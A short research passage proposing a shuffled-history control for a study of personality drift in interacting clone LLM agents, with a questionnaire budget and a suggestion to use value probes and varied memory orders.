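The simplest way to fill the gap may be to add a condition with shuffled history to *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. In its two simulated settings, interacting agents' personality scores drifted by 1.68 and 1.63 points, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 when the prompt was unchanged, so nearly half of the apparent drift was within the range of ordinary noise. The difference persisted when the experimenters questioned the frozen agents again at temperature zero. Drift also appeared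 in a version that kept verbatim excerpts of the conversations.

Those excerpts are suitable for a display shuffle. With eight runs in each of the two settings, testing the original order and each of five shuffles three times would take 16 × 6 × 3 = 288 questionnaires per agent. Replacing the personality questions with value probes would give the first direct measurement of how much display order alone changes an agent's values. Testing for path dependence would also require building the memories in different arrival orders, as in the crossed design.
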